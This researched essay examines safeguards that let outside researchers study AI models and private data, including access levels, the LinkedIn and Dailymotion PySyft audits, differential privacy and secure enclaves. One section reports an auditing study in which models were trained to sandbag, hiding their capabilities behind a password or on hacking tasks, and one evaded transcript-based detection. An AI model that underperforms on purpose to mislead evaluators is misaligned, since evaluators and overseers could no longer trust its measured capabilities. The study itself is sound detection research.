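# Access pilots for outside AI researchers: the safeguards used and the research they allowed

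## What outside researchers need and what can leak

An access pilot is a trial in which outside researchers study an AI system owned by someone else, usually a company, under controls meant to prevent leaks. Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone with a copy can run) on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a program send prompts and receive replies. An API is enough for customers and some researchers, but other researchers need to see or change what happens inside the model. The pilots are meant to let them do so without giving the model away.

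Structured access means letting outsiders use or study a system through a controlled channel without giving them a copy. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, proposed it as a way to release AI to users at large. The developer restricts what people can do with the system and prevents them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. GovAI's shorter account, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, adds that developers could give researchers special logins with deeper access than paying customers have. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, then asked how little access such a login could provide and still allow a given study.

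Giving researchers a copy of the model is simpler, but an early case ended in a leak. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent. Meta had chosen the recipients but could not control the file once they had it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the case in a Google-supported report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

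### Looking for a hidden capability

An external evaluator (a person or body outside the developer that tests its model) may want to know whether a model is sandbagging, which means concealing a skill such as breaking into computers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) turned this problem into a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to identify those two. One of them, Cedar, was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that the red team had trained to imitate a Llama model with 8 billion unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises.

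The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours studying the models' answers, reading transcripts, running automated tools over them and trying many different prompts. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and wrote that Cedar, which was a sandbagger, was the only one fit to deploy. Cedar reproduced the mistakes of a real weaker model, so none looked deliberate. In an easier practice round, the red team had made its two sandbaggers by simply instructing models to underperform, and the transcripts exposed one of them without a false alarm. Answers can therefore reveal a sandbagger, but not one that carefully imitates a weaker model.

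During the same phase the blue team also looked at activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. It trained probes, small classifiers that use those numbers to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave clearly raised scores on Cedar across many tests. But the red team had taught two of the models to overuse double negatives, and that harmless habit raised the scores too. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them, although the scores on Cedar pointed in the right direction.

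Fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further, worked best. The blue team was allowed to use it in a second phase of 80 person-hours. Training on a single worked solution restored Cedar's full performance, and the team's stated confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team still got only two out of five correct overall. Some honest models also improved, one of them by 10 percentage points on a science test, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises, where later analysis showed that one example would have raised Oak's score by 35 points.

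Researchers could also use steering, which means changing a model's activations during a run to see how its behaviour changes. If damping an internal signal made a weak model competent, that would be causal evidence that the signal had been holding it back, which a probe cannot provide. Taylor and colleagues suggest steering for future work but did not try it. After the game, they added random noise to the models' weights, and accuracy rose slightly more on tasks where a model was sandbagging. The difference was too small and inconsistent to separate the sandbagging models from the others.

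The game used open models whose weights the blue team held, so it provides evidence about the methods but little evidence about how any closed model would fare. Both sandbagging models also came from the same base model, and a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides a skill for its own reasons. Still, the two approaches that worked best against Cedar both need more than the model's replies to prompts.

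### Three depths of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these needs into three levels. The table applies these levels to the search for a hidden capability.

| Depth | What the evaluator can do | Use in the example | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and see outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or a version without safety training | Read transcripts, vary prompts | Little about the internals, though outputs can help a rival train an imitation |
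| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each next word-piece, and fine-tune on the evaluator's own data | Train on a worked solution, do limited probing | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
| White-box | See and change activations, see gradients (the signals that guide training) and fine-tune towards a custom objective | Probe fully, steer | Possibly parts of the weights, or even all of them |

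The categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it counts as grey-box access because the evaluator supplies data and never works on the weights directly. Charnock and colleagues list a limited view of activations under grey-box access and full access to them under white-box. White-box access does not require possession of the weights, since an evaluator can work on activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

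The same authors combine depth with two other things an evaluator needs, information and time, to define three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, such as the system prompt and a list of safety measures.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, including how the developer ran its own tests.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, up to full internal reports and details of the training data.

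AL1 and AL2 assume at least 20 working days, and AL3 more. The figure comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues think companies can provide AL2 today. They call AL3 experimental, and as of January 2026 they knew of no external evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Evaluators also need enough time, since the blue team had all the access it needed but missed Oak because it ran out of time.

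Some studies need only shallow access to a model. Bucknall and Trager divide access into five categories: sampling (getting outputs), fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and "meta", which covers training data, related models and background facts. They coded 66 safety papers by the access each had used and interviewed 12 researchers. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models used only an API. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, did so, nor did any of the 19 on alignment, most of which involved fine-tuning. The sample leans towards industry because the search started from the publications of five AI organisations, and the papers date from 2020 to early 2023. But the interviews also suggest that research depends on access, since seven researchers, all at universities, said it often decided which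 projects they took on.

Researchers can also reach wrong conclusions when they lack background facts about a model. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method involving human feedback, and learned after publication that the developer had not used that method on it.

They observe in their taxonomy that a researcher can often use a model's internals without looking at them, which matters a great deal for the pilots. Fitting a probe requires a computation on activations, but the researcher may only need the finished probe and its scores. Likewise, a researcher can switch off part of a model and watch the effect without knowing the values that were there before. In such cases, the researcher's code can run where the model is held, and only the results need to be sent back. The interviewees disagreed about the limits of this approach. One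 thought that some internal structures could be mapped without the researcher seeing them, while another objected that any such scheme would reveal the number and sizes of the model's layers.

### What can leak, and who would lose by it

The developer has the most money to lose from a leak. Weights can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and anyone who steals them has the whole product. A good architecture, meaning the type, number and size of a model's layers, would let a competitor reach the same performance with less computing power. Even without being shown the architecture, an evaluator who sees next-word probabilities can work out some of the model's dimensions from them. Training sets may also include user data, such as what people wrote or uploaded on a company's other services. Leaking that data would harm those people as well as the developer, and data-protection law may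 forbid sharing it at all.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions, methods and metrics confidential. If test questions end up in training data, a later model can score well because it has seen them. A developer who knows exactly what an evaluator measures can also tune a model to that measurement. Volkswagen did roughly this with its cars, whose software detected the conditions of the official emissions test.

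Hazardous information can also leak. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain material that would help an attacker. The findings can be more dangerous than the test itself if they include a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers and AI developers both want to prevent such leaks, though the public has the most at stake.

Hurel and colleagues worked with 39 experts to rate the security risks of different types of model access, and they present the ratings as indicative. They judged the ability to modify a model's internals to be the most dangerous, because an intruder could make lasting changes, and found that every type of access carries some risk. Their risk categories cover theft, reconstruction and manipulation of models, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and logins that stay active after they are needed. They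 don't cover the risk that a developer keeps an evaluator's questions.

### Why evaluators' secrets are protected worst

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a position paper by Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), describes that gap using sets. Let Pₘ be the information the model's owner wants to keep private and Rₑ the information the evaluator requires. If Pₘ ∩ Rₑ is not empty, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide, which creates a privacy problem. Let Pₑ be the information the evaluator wants to keep private and Rₘ the information the owner requires. If Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is also not empty, the problem is mutual.

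Developers want assurance that evaluators stay within agreed bounds and handle sensitive material safely. The obvious way to get it is to watch what evaluators do, but this reveals the evaluators' private test questions, which developers have no particular need to read.

Evaluators usually reach a closed model through an API on the developer's servers, where the developer could record every prompt. Some developers promise certain customers that they will retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether evaluators get that promise or how anyone would check it. Developers also take part in evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator who insists on better terms may get no access. Most technical proposals also favor the developer. In one, the model's owner must read and approve all audit code before it runs, which protects the model but exposes the evaluator's methods. Secure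 enclaves, which are hardware-protected environments designed to keep the machine's operator from reading their memory, are among the few approaches meant to protect both the model and the evaluator's methods.

The paper names no developer that misused an evaluator's questions. Its evidence is that developers have the opportunity to do so and evaluators have no guarantee that they won't. It also cites some signs that test-makers take the risk seriously. For example, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. This evidence seems enough to support the claim that evaluators' secrets are the least protected, but not a claim that developers are stealing them.

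The strongest objection to secrecy is that it can make tests worse. After one outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off, but they would rather tell evaluators more about the model than show developers more of the tests, even if evaluators then rediscover things the developer already knew. They also respond to the related worry that nobody could check a secret evaluation, saying that an accreditation body could vet the evaluators.

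### Five points of control

Hurel and colleagues divide safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual ones, which helps decide who should do what. Following a study from beginning to end makes it easier to see where a secret could leak.

The first step is deciding who gets access. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes groups to which a developer may grant different kinds of access, including government institutes, trusted auditors, research communities and the general public. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could decide case by case, giving the deepest access to the people it trusts most. Vetting is necessary but gives little protection on its own, since LLaMA's weights leaked even though Meta had vetted applicants.

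Developers can also restrict what code may run. A reviewer can read each submission, or the system can enforce an allow-list, a list of the only operations that submitted code may call. Researchers can prepare their code on mock data (invented data or a stand-in model in the same format as the real one) and submit it once it works. In the running example, the developer would approve a script that fits a probe and reject one that copies out the weights. The drawback of human review is that the reviewer sees the evaluator's method.

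The developer could see the evaluator's questions if the code runs on the developer's servers, and the evaluator could see the model's weights if it runs on the evaluator's. A third party can host the model instead, as the National Deep Inference Fabric does for open models in the United States, or both sides can rely on a secure enclave.

The fourth control is egress control, which limits or checks the data that leaves. It is needed because even approved code in a safe place produces output. A full record of a model's activations could reveal a lot about the model, unlike a probe's accuracy score, which reveals very little. For personal data, the limit can be a privacy budget, which caps how much the answers a researcher receives may disclose about any one person.

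The last issue is what may be published. Evaluators may need to withhold a working attack, and developers may ask to remove trade secrets, but a developer that can have material removed can also suppress an unwelcome finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. The contracts that would show the extent of this influence are rarely public.

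A pilot is evidence for any of these controls only if the control was in operation during the pilot. Engineers may have designed a safeguard that nobody switched on, and a company may announce one without saying whether it applied to a particular test. A pilot that protects a freely downloadable model, or questions already on the internet, can show that the controls run and that research is feasible under them. But in such a pilot no one has a reason to break in, and no company has to decide whether to trust the controls with something it needs to protect. If the public record does not mention a control, it should be listed as "unknown".

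## Reviewed code and privacy budgets: the LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits

In 2023 outside researchers studied real user data at LinkedIn, the professional network, and Dailymotion, a French video platform, without receiving a copy of it. Each company kept its data on a server and let the researchers' code run there. The servers ran PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets researchers submit code and, once it is approved, run it on assets they cannot see.

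### How a question becomes an answer

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* teaches the procedure using a log of prompts and replies from GPT-2, an early language model that anyone can download. In the example, an auditor wants to know how toxic the replies are.

1. The owner starts a server and loads two versions of the log. One is real and the other is mock data with the same size, columns and data types.
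2. The auditor registers an account, downloads the mock log and writes a Python program that works on it. In this case the program passes each reply to a classifier that scores toxicity.
3. The auditor ties the program to one named dataset and submits it with a description of the project.
4. The owner reads the code, tries it on the mock data and decides whether to allow it. The two sides may discuss changes first.
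5. The code runs on the real log, on the owner's server. The auditor downloads the toxicity scores and never sees the replies.

In the tutorial, the owner sees the real result before releasing it and can therefore check both the code and what leaves the server. An ordinary API supports only the queries its builders anticipated, whereas PySyft lets an auditor propose any analysis that can be written in Python. Somebody at the company usually has to read the code, though.

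This is the simplest of five setups that OpenMined has proposed. The auditor never sees the data, so they have to trust that the owner loaded the genuine log and didn't edit or swap it. The more elaborate setups add ways to verify this, but the pilots used the simplest one, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), a paper from a Georgetown University policy centre.

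### The Christchurch Call pilots

The pilots grew out of the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. They made the pledge after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and live-streamed the shooting on Facebook. Members also promised to review whether their algorithms steer people towards such content, but they found it hard to agree on how outsiders could check. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter launched the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes to fund tools for these outside checks, and OpenMined built them.

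The first phase ended on 11 November 2023. It involved two platforms and four external researchers, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website. The LinkedIn dataset had about 70 million rows. OpenDP, which develops open-source privacy software, says each row held the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of video recommendations.

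*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of the audits. It describes the four researchers, three of whom worked from the United States and one from Britain, as independent, but it also describes the LinkedIn queries in the first person. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the initiative's 2024 technical report, and all four are co-authors of the later paper, which lists their affiliation as OpenMined. So the researchers were outsiders to the platforms but probably not to OpenMined, and much of the public detail comes from people with a stake in PySyft.

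Some accounts add Twitter as a third platform. Beers and Toner mention "similar collaborations" with Twitter and LinkedIn, and Twitter had planned one. Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* set a modest first milestone of having outsiders use synthetic data to replicate the company's study of how it amplified political content. Twitter hoped to share the actual data after that. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that Twitter's legal chief, Vijaya Gadde, was still praising the work at the September 2022 launch.

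Elon Musk then took over Twitter and fired Gadde and members of the machine-learning ethics team. A commentary in the NZ Herald reported that the whole team New Zealand had planned to work with was gone. Contacts at Twitter later affirmed the company's support for the Call, according to a separate NZ Herald article, but that support did not include giving researchers data. Wagh and colleagues and the UK case study list only LinkedIn and Dailymotion, as does OpenMined's *PySyft featured in UK DSIT Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*. None of these accounts describes an outside researcher getting an answer from real Twitter data. The count should therefore be two, with Twitter as a sponsor that had planned its own pilot.

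### What a privacy budget does

Code review protects users only if the reviewer notices the privacy risk. Suppose a researcher asks how many employees of a firm saw a certain post, and then asks again with one employee left out. Each count looks harmless, but the difference between them reveals whether that employee saw the post.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to every answer. Let M be the noisy procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

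Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and a less accurate answer. The noise added to a count usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharply peaked bell shape. As OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft* shows, the distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most one person can change the true answer.

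Suppose 12,000 people saw a job advert. One person can change that count by 1, so the sensitivity is 1. If the researcher uses ε = 0.5 of the privacy budget, the scale of the noise is 1/0.5 = 2, and 19 answers out of 20 will fall within 6 of the true count. The researcher might receive 12,003, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose, but the same noise would make a true count of 4 useless. A snoop who starts out thinking a given person is equally likely to be in the data or not can be at most 62% confident after seeing the answer, because e^0.5 is about 1.65 and 1.65/2.65 is 0.62.

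Repeated questions weaken this protection. If the server adds fresh noise each time, a researcher can ask the same question 100 times and average the replies. This shrinks the typical error tenfold, to about 0.3, so the average is almost the exact count. The privacy loss also adds up, to 100 × 0.5 = 50, which makes the guarantee meaningless.

With a privacy budget of 2, the server would instead answer four questions at ε = 0.5 each and refuse the fifth. The snoop's confidence could reach at most 88%. A researcher who needs only the one count would get a more accurate answer by using the whole budget on a single query, since one answer at ε = 2 has half the typical error of the average of four answers at 0.5. Researchers therefore have a good reason to get their code right on mock data first.

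Each row in LinkedIn's data was a session, and one member can have many sessions, so a system that hides only single rows protects frequent users less than people might expect from the word "private". If a member can appear in up to 30 rows, hiding that member in a count of sessions takes 30 times as much noise as hiding one row. Even that much noise would be negligible against 70 million rows.

### Who enforced a budget

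The UK case study describes the queries as differentially private, with a privacy budget that the data owner set and PySyft enforced automatically. It does not distinguish between LinkedIn and Dailymotion. Beers and Toner describe no budget in their account of Dailymotion. They write that the researchers submitted a topic, code and an explanation, and that the company reviewed the proposal and let the code run.

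Wagh and colleagues resolve most of the conflict. LinkedIn required differential privacy and applied a budget to each request. Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, and its data governance team reviewed every query. However, the same paper calls a measure of inequality on Dailymotion "differentially private". The researchers may have added noise there themselves, but the paper does not describe a budget that Dailymotion enforced.

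How LinkedIn's budget worked is less clear. According to OpenDP, LinkedIn required the researchers to write their queries with OpenDP's library, and LinkedIn's data managers set the budget for each. That fits OpenMined's guide to differential privacy, which explains that PySyft has no built-in support for the technique, so researchers can add the noise in the code they submit, and both sides must track how much of the budget has been used. An older version of PySyft did have a built-in mechanism, which one of its designers describes in *Conducting a Differential Privacy User Study*. LinkedIn's budget may therefore have been enforced automatically, as the UK case study describes, or enforcement may have depended partly on someone at LinkedIn checking the code.

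The missing value of ε is a bigger gap. The UK case study, OpenDP, and Wagh and colleagues all omit it, so readers can't tell whether LinkedIn's members had strong protection or almost none. These accounts also give no limit on the total across all requests, and without one, a budget for each request would not stop the averaging trick. LinkedIn knew how to set such a limit. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes an in-house system for marketing data that protects whole users and enforces a strict budget. It is unknown whether the audits used anything like it.

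The survey *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that such silence is common in industry. Some companies, however, publish their ε values. Facebook's maps of movement during the Covid pandemic used ε = 1 per day for each of two measures, according to the blog *Ted is writing things*.

Wagh and colleagues also propose stronger safeguards, including encryption that combines answers from many data holders without revealing any individual answer. The audits did not use these safeguards and each relied on a single coordinating server. The authors considered access control sufficient when combined with LinkedIn's noise or Dailymotion's reviewers.

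### What the researchers could find out

At LinkedIn the researchers asked whether viewing activity differed between industries and how the choice of recommendation algorithm affected job adverts. They compared the share of posts in 18 industry categories with US employment statistics. Technology, finance and law appeared two to three times as often as their share of jobs would predict, while service work and government appeared less often. Wagh and colleagues present this as a sign that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias. That seems too strong, because LinkedIn attracts office professionals and the skew could come from who posts there. A dataset of top-ranked posts also doesn't show which posts the algorithm ranked lower.

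Wagh and colleagues write that the LinkedIn queries would have been impossible without mock data, but the mock set was smaller and cleaner than the real one. Its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real values had long tails and many outliers. Code that worked on the mock data ran into unforeseen problems on the real data, and the researchers had to make further requests to learn what the real data looked like. Under differential privacy, every such request uses up some of the privacy budget. Long tails also increase the noise, because extreme values raise the sensitivity of sums and averages.

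At Dailymotion, researchers mainly studied whether the recommendation algorithms promoted suggestive videos. They compared how often each of three algorithms recommended a video with the company's internal suggestiveness score, which combined signals of violence and sexual content. Algorithm A, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores. Algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5, and Wagh and colleagues suspect this was a deliberate policy to protect advertisers or comply with regulation. Beers and Toner present the overall finding, that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos, as reassuring. However, the finding depends on Dailymotion's own score, and the researchers could not see the data, so they had little chance to check how well the score measured suggestiveness.

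They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally each algorithm spread its recommendations. It is 0 if every item gets the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 if a single item gets them all.

| Platform and algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
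| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

The gap between Dailymotion's two algorithms is large and comes from one dataset, so it is probably the most solid result here. The results for LinkedIn's two rankers are too close to tell apart because their error ranges overlap. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* highlights the contrast between the platforms, but LinkedIn's data included only the first post of each session. Professional posts and video recommendations may also differ for reasons unrelated to the algorithms.

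These descriptive facts are useful and were new to the public, but they don't closely match the initiative's original purpose. The published questions concern industries, job adverts, suggestive videos and inequality, and none is about whether an algorithm leads people towards terrorist content.

Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's pilot needed no extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. OpenMined adds that this freed the researchers from legal liability. Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) lists a global research network as an aim for later phases.

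### Searching a language model's training data

The same procedure works on other kinds of data. EleutherAI, a non-profit that does open research on language models, used it with OpenMined to let an outside evaluator search a training dataset for dangerous biological knowledge. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted more than 200,000 documents. The evaluator wrote code using mock data, and EleutherAI reviewed the code before it ran on the real documents.

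The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: *Bacillus subtilis* (a soil bacterium), influenza and RSV (a common respiratory virus). The code ranked documents by a standard keyword score, which rises when a term is frequent in one document and rare in the others. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 documents that the code flagged and released only a summary.

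| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant (precision) | Relevant documents that the search found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search was good enough to show that the material was present, which was all the evaluator wanted to learn. It would be a poor way to find every dangerous document, since it missed about two in five documents on RSV and influenza, many of which described products and reagents. The team could calculate these rates only because it already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator in a real audit wouldn't have that list, and EleutherAI concludes that evaluators should test their methods independently before running them on data they can't see.

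Only one of the three data sources was private. Falcon-RefinedWeb and OpenOrca are public collections, and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied the third because it was rich in material on the three organisms. EleutherAI names no model trained on the mixture and had no commercial secrets in the data. The project shows that an outsider can use PySyft to get useful answers about a training set, but it provides little evidence that a company would allow this with its own data.

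### Do privacy and trade secrets still justify refusal?

The UK case study appears to be OpenMined's own text, since it invites readers to contact "us" on Slack. It draws the sweeping conclusion from the Christchurch pilots that "privacy, security, and IP are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems. Beers and Toner are slightly more careful and write that companies can't use these reasons as "conclusive excuses".

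The pilots support the claim best where it concerns users' privacy. LinkedIn and Dailymotion had real people's data to protect, and both agreed to let outsiders query it. But the strength of the protection is unknown because ε has not been published, and Wagh and colleagues report no attempt to attack either system. According to the case study, PySyft was also not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help, which a company could fairly have cited as a reason to wait.

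Differential privacy does not protect trade secrets, because it hides individuals and not facts about a business. A competitor might want to know that algorithm A carried 77% of Dailymotion's traffic, or that two other algorithms stopped at a score of 0.5, and noise calibrated to hide one viewer would barely blur either fact. Only Dailymotion's right to refuse protected them. The platforms' most valuable secrets, their ranking algorithms, were never at risk, because the researchers queried logs of what the algorithms had already done. They could not give an algorithm an invented user to see what it recommended, change one of its signals, or examine its internals. The pilots therefore can't show that a company could safely allow such studies. OpenMined's later trials with secure enclaves reuse the submit-and-approve procedure but let evaluators bring their own inputs.

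The owner's veto is the most serious limit on the claim. In every deployment that Beers and Toner knew of, the owner could approve or deny each question, and they do not report how many questions, if any, the companies turned down. A company that fears an embarrassing answer can still refuse the question without citing privacy. It can also tamper with the log, which the simplest setup would not detect. EleutherAI likewise left it to future work to prove that the results are genuine.

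Beers and Toner accept that software cannot solve this and suggest legislation as a fallback. They cite the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to open internal data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

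## Secure enclaves and the 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute

At LinkedIn and Dailymotion, only the companies had secrets to protect. When an outside evaluator tests a language model for dangerous biological knowledge, both sides may have secrets: the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. Neither side can then safely run the test on the other's computer. A secure enclave is meant to solve this by preventing the computer's operator from accessing the weights or questions inside it. In 2024, OpenMined tried one with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), using public material in place of real secrets.

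### How an enclave works

A cloud company could read the data of people who rent its computers, or it could run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves guard against both risks. The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

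A different key encrypts everything an enclave holds in memory. The chip creates this key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician who removed the memory modules would find only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it saves to disk.

Encryption is no help if the wrong program is running inside, so users also need evidence of what is running. They get it through attestation, in which the chip signs a report on the enclave's software:

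1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The layers run from the firmware (the basic software that starts the hardware) through the operating system to the application.
2. The user sends the enclave a random number, and the chip signs a report containing this number and the hashes. Because the number is new, nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
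3. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares each hash with the value it should have. If anything differs, the user sends no data.
4. If everything matches, the user sends the data over an encrypted connection tied to a key in the report.

In some existing systems, an attacker can exploit a weakness in the last step to silently divert the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

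The comparison in step 3 only works if the user knows the right hashes. Software makers can publish their source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and the same hash. Users can compile it themselves or rely on someone they trust to do it. If an operator has swapped in other software, one honest person who rebuilds the original can expose the switch.

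Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own protection. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examined how the H100 works with a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs on an ordinary processor with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The GPU has its own burned-in key and signs an attestation report with room for 64 measurements. The user's software compares these measurements with a list of correct values from NVIDIA.

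Data is encrypted as it travels between the two processors. The GPU has to decrypt the data to compute on it, and a hardware firewall keeps the host computer out. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, though *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the later B100 does.

### What users still have to trust

The scheme depends on the chip maker. If the secrets burned into its chips leaked, or it mishandled the keys behind its certificates, someone could sign convincing reports for an enclave that offered no protection. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat a user. That is true only while the hardware and software have no serious flaws, because an operator who found one could cheat users alone.

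Users also have to accept some software they cannot inspect. AMD and Intel keep their lowest layers of firmware closed, so nobody outside the companies can rebuild them and compute the expected hashes. According to the same paper, the danger is limited because every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard to target one of them, and because users can reject versions older than a minimum they set.

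NVIDIA's system is harder to assess. Gu and colleagues had to piece together how it works from patents, published driver code and intercepted messages between components. They scanned about 4.2 million positions in the H100's control registers from the host, as an attacker might. Protected mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what those registers do. The host could also follow the status of some commands sent to the GPU, although their contents were encrypted. The team could not reach a conclusion about the data path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's standard system for GPU programs, because important parts of CUDA are closed-source.

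Attestation doesn't make the software inside an enclave safe either. If the operating system allows remote login, an administrator can log in after the chip has signed the report and change the program. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many servers. A Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a protected virtual machine and read its data despite the memory encryption. The paper's remedy is to give decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation. The manufacturers' enclave software can also have flaws. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical ones in Intel's TDX software in November.

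Researchers also continue to publish attacks on enclaves, including physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which exploit indirect clues such as timing. One example is *DDRop* (2026), by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, which covers Intel and AMD machines. In mid-November 2026, AMD still had to deliver firmware fixes for two newer attacks on its SEV-SNP technology, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

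### Protecting two users from each other

All of this protects a single customer from a cloud company. In an evaluation, two customers share the machine, and the hardware does not protect them from each other. If the model's owner wrote all the software in the enclave and included a line that sent the test questions back to the owner, the chip would still sign a genuine attestation report.

Trask, Messing and colleagues use a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, names the owner of the larger one, deletes both numbers and shuts down. One of them rents an enclave and starts the program. Both check the attestation report before sending in their balances. The one who rented the enclave can turn it off but has no other advantage.

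If that millionaire secretly added a line that printed both balances, the hash would change and the other millionaire would send nothing. But attestation only shows which program is running, so people still have to check what the program does. If the agreed program had included the line from the start and the other millionaire had overlooked it, the hash would match and the balances would leak.

The two also need to agree on how many times the comparison may run. Someone who could run it repeatedly with invented balances would learn whether the other's fortune was above or below each one. Each run would halve the range of possible values, so 20 runs would locate a fortune of up to $1 billion to within about $1,000.

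In an AI evaluation, the weights and the test questions take the place of the bank balances. The enclave runs code only after both parties have read and approved it. The developer checks that the code won't copy the weights into the results, and the evaluator checks that it won't send the questions out. This extends PySyft's submit-and-approve procedure from one owner to two, but it also prevents either side from keeping its code secret. The 2026 test of a Google model was meant to solve this by allowing hidden code that calls only approved operations.

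### How the trial ran

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported the trial in November 2024 in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Most of them worked at OpenMined, four at Anthropic and one at the UK institute. Beers and Toner, who also describe the trial, are somewhat more independent but have ties to OpenMined, which has thanked their Georgetown centre for early funding and support and lists Toner among the people who helped guide PySyft.

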